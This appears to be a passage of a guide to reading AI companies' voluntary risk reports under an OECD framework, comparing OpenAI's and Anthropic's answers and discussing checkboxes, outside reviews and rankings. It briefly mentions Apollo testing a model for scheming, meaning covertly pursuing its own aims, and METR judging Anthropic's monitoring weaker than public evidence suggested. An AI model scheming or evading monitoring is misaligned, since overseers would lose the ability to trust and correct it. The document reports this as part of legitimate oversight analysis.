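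The independence of safety staff matters because a launch date puts pressure on everyone who answers to the head of product. The form has an "independent advisory body" box in question 21, and 28A gives "dedicated safety teams" as an example of research investment, but neither shows whom the safety staff report to. The answers to 2A and 21A sometimes do, for instance when one executive both proposes a release and approves it. Otherwise the reader has to ask the company, ideally who manages the person who can block a release and whether that manager's bonus depends on the launch.

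Readers need some knowledge from outside the report to tell which practices the law requires. A developer that calls its published risk framework a voluntary commitment may be required to publish one under Californian law. If so, the description can still be useful, but the company deserves no extra credit for publishing the framework.

After these answers, it helps to follow one safeguard through the whole report. A hospital considering a transcription tool might look at how the supplier handles wrong transcripts. It would check how the supplier tests for them (2), what happens after a complaint (2B), who monitors the product in use (13) and who keeps the records (23). If the answers describe different teams, or cover nothing after testing, the hospital has good reason to ask the supplier about it.

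### OpenAI and Anthropic on the same questions

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported under version 1 in April 2025 and have since filed new reports under version 2.0. The comparison below uses their version 1 reports to show how to read a report. It does not assess what either company discloses now.

OpenAI gave a substantive answer about how it ranks risks. It sorts them by type, assesses their likelihood and potential impact, and classes them as acceptable, in need of mitigation, or unacceptable. An unacceptable risk leads to redesign, escalation or avoidance. The answer covers everyday harms, such as biased outputs and privacy problems, as well as help with biological attacks. But it doesn't explain where the boundaries between the classes lie. OpenAI referred to "defined risk thresholds" without defining them, so an outsider could not tell whether a given risk should have stopped a release.

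Anthropic answered the same question with one sentence directing readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on its website.

Asked how tests affect decisions, OpenAI said that model developers, product teams, risk reviewers and others examine the results and set priorities based on impact, feasibility and the risk thresholds. OpenAI didn't make clear who prevails if the product team and the risk reviewers disagree. "Feasibility" also deserves a follow-up question, because it could mean that OpenAI delays fixing a serious risk if the fix is difficult. Anthropic again referred readers to its Transparency Hub.

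Asked about outside experts, OpenAI named two groups that had tested its o1 model. Apollo looked for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, and METR tested how well the model could work autonomously and do AI research. Readers can look up both sets of tests in the o1 system card. But OpenAI publishes such findings "where possible and relevant", and it decides when that is. It also writes its own system cards, so a match between a card and the report shows only that the two are consistent. A statement from Apollo or METR would be better evidence. Anthropic again referred to the hub.

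Of Anthropic's 39 answers, 33 did little more than send readers to its own web pages. Another was just "yes", and the other five had some content of their own, including one explaining that all staff learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy when they join. Anthropic's answer on governance cited its status as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legally stated public purpose, but did not mention the board or anyone who can stop a release.

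OpenAI's report was clearly the better one to read, but that doesn't show that OpenAI managed risk better, because Anthropic's hub may have contained full answers to every question. To compare the two companies fairly, a researcher would have to find the hub as it stood in April 2025, for example in a web archive. Anyone who relies on a report full of links should save copies of the linked pages on the day they read them.

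A customer should expect different things from a small company's report. Bogen and colleagues found that smaller developers often wrote in detail about testing and risk assessment, where they had technical strengths, but had little to report on governance. Halden, the invented legal-research firm, has 30 employees, too few for a safety team separate from its product team. But it can name the lawyer who may block a release, and admit that the managing director may overrule her. That answer requires only candour, so a customer can expect it from a firm of any size. If a small firm has no independent staff, the customer should look for occasional checks by an outsider.

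A long list of standards is a poor substitute, since a firm can cite a standard without holding a certificate for it.

### What a tick shows

Checkboxes make reports quick to compare. A customer can find out in a few minutes which of ten suppliers report using outside red teamers. Checkboxes also make it harder for a supplier to avoid a subject by writing about something else.

A tick does not show how extensive a practice is, how many of the company's products it covers, when the company last did it, or what the company found. A company that hired two testers for an afternoon last year can tick "independent third-party red teaming", and so can one that pays three laboratories to attack every new model for a month. The extra question about national AI safety institutes helps distinguish some of these cases, but most boxes have no such follow-up.

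The list of boxes shows respondents what a well-run organisation is supposed to do, which makes it tempting to tick too many. An employee who is unsure whether a two-hour exercise counts as internal red teaming has a good reason to tick the box and little reason not to, since nobody verifies the answer. A blank box is also ambiguous, because the company may lack the practice or may have described it under "other".

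The ticked boxes can help a reader decide which written answers to read closely and which evidence to request, but they shouldn't be added up, because a total gives very different measures equal weight. In 9A, on copyright, a company gets one tick for consulting a lawyer about intellectual property, even if the lawyer is defending the company's own patents, and one tick for keeping data from large-scale piracy sites out of training.

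### What an outside reviewer can find

Public documents on AI risk may leave material out, sometimes for good reasons such as security or customers' privacy. An outside reviewer with access to the full version can tell whether the missing material would strengthen or weaken the company's claims, but a reader of the public version can't.

Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of the risk report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version could not have reached that view from the same examples.

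METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, which it attributed mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This matters to anyone relying on the claim, because reassurance based on limited capabilities weakens as the models improve. METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

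An outside review may cover only one model or one part of a document, and it reflects the judgement of the people who wrote it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has sections on redactions in its risk reports and on the selection, timing and access of external reviewers. These are sensible things to check in any outside review a company cites. A reader should find out who chose the reviewer, whether the reviewer saw the redacted material, and whether they were free to publish criticism.

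Many of the organisations on the OECD's list may never have had such a review, but a business customer can do a smaller one itself. It can sign a confidentiality agreement and ask to see the documents behind two or three answers, such as the latest test results or the incident log. It can also write the statements it relies on into the contract, so that the supplier has a contractual obligation beyond its voluntary report. Researchers and members of the public don't have this leverage, so they depend on companies to give outsiders access and on those outsiders to publish what they find.

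### The dispute over voluntary reports and rankings

Critics of unverified reporting worry that companies will use it for public relations. Bogen and colleagues support the framework but warn that observers and the companies themselves may come to see the reports as a public relations exercise or one more compliance task unless people understand how companies carry out the practices they describe. They also doubt that public reporting alone can ensure that companies manage risk thoroughly.

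Defenders reply that the reports are useful even if nobody verifies them. One benefit is internal discipline, which several participants described to the OECD after the first round and which doesn't depend on outsiders believing the report. A company could get much of this benefit from a private exercise, but a public report has a deadline and needs wording that every department can accept, so it is harder to put off awkward questions.

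Peer learning is a more doubtful benefit. A company can borrow a good idea from a rival's report even if the rival rarely follows its own procedure. But if the procedure exists mainly on paper, the company can't learn how much it costs, how long it delays a release or whether it catches any problems. Those are the things a company most needs to know before copying a procedure, and first-round reports contained little information about them.

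The framework has also made limited progress towards common terms. The Tokyo researchers noted that organisations often use words such as "safety" and "robustness" differently, and proposed a shared glossary. Version 2.0 defines red teaming and AI agents in notes, but it does not define safety or robustness, although Question 28 has boxes for both.

The sharpest disagreement is about scores. Critics of the Tokyo researchers' draft scoring system feared that rankings would distort incentives and drive participants away. The researchers concluded that taking part should earn "recognition of effort", and that any evaluation should be qualitative and consider context. Several of the companies they consulted thought even a modest report should be celebrated.

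The worry about distorted incentives is well founded, and version 2.0 strengthens it, because a score based on ticked boxes would reward companies for ticking more of them. The prediction that scores would deter companies has less support. It comes from people at one meeting, some of whom may have had an interest in avoiding a low score, and nobody has tested it. Recognising effort is fair to a school or a ten-person start-up that has volunteered, but it doesn't help a hospital choose between two suppliers that both made an effort.

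The Future of Life Institute already ranks the largest developers in its index and publishes what it thinks each should improve. So if the OECD avoids scores, it mostly protects smaller companies that no outside group has the time to assess.

A similar objection applies strongly to compulsory audits, because a small firm that has to pay an auditor before it can publish a voluntary report will probably not publish. But Bogen and colleagues proposed only that companies disclose any independent audit they have had. A firm without an audit could answer "none" without paying for one. Some companies might dislike a visible "none" next to a rival's audit, but that would deter them much less than an auditor's bill. Readers could then tell which companies have had an audit, which they can't do today.

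Bogen and colleagues also suggest that civil society groups could recognise companies that report sufficiently and have robust governance. A group could judge the reporting from the OECD's website, but it would need evidence that companies don't usually publish to judge the governance.
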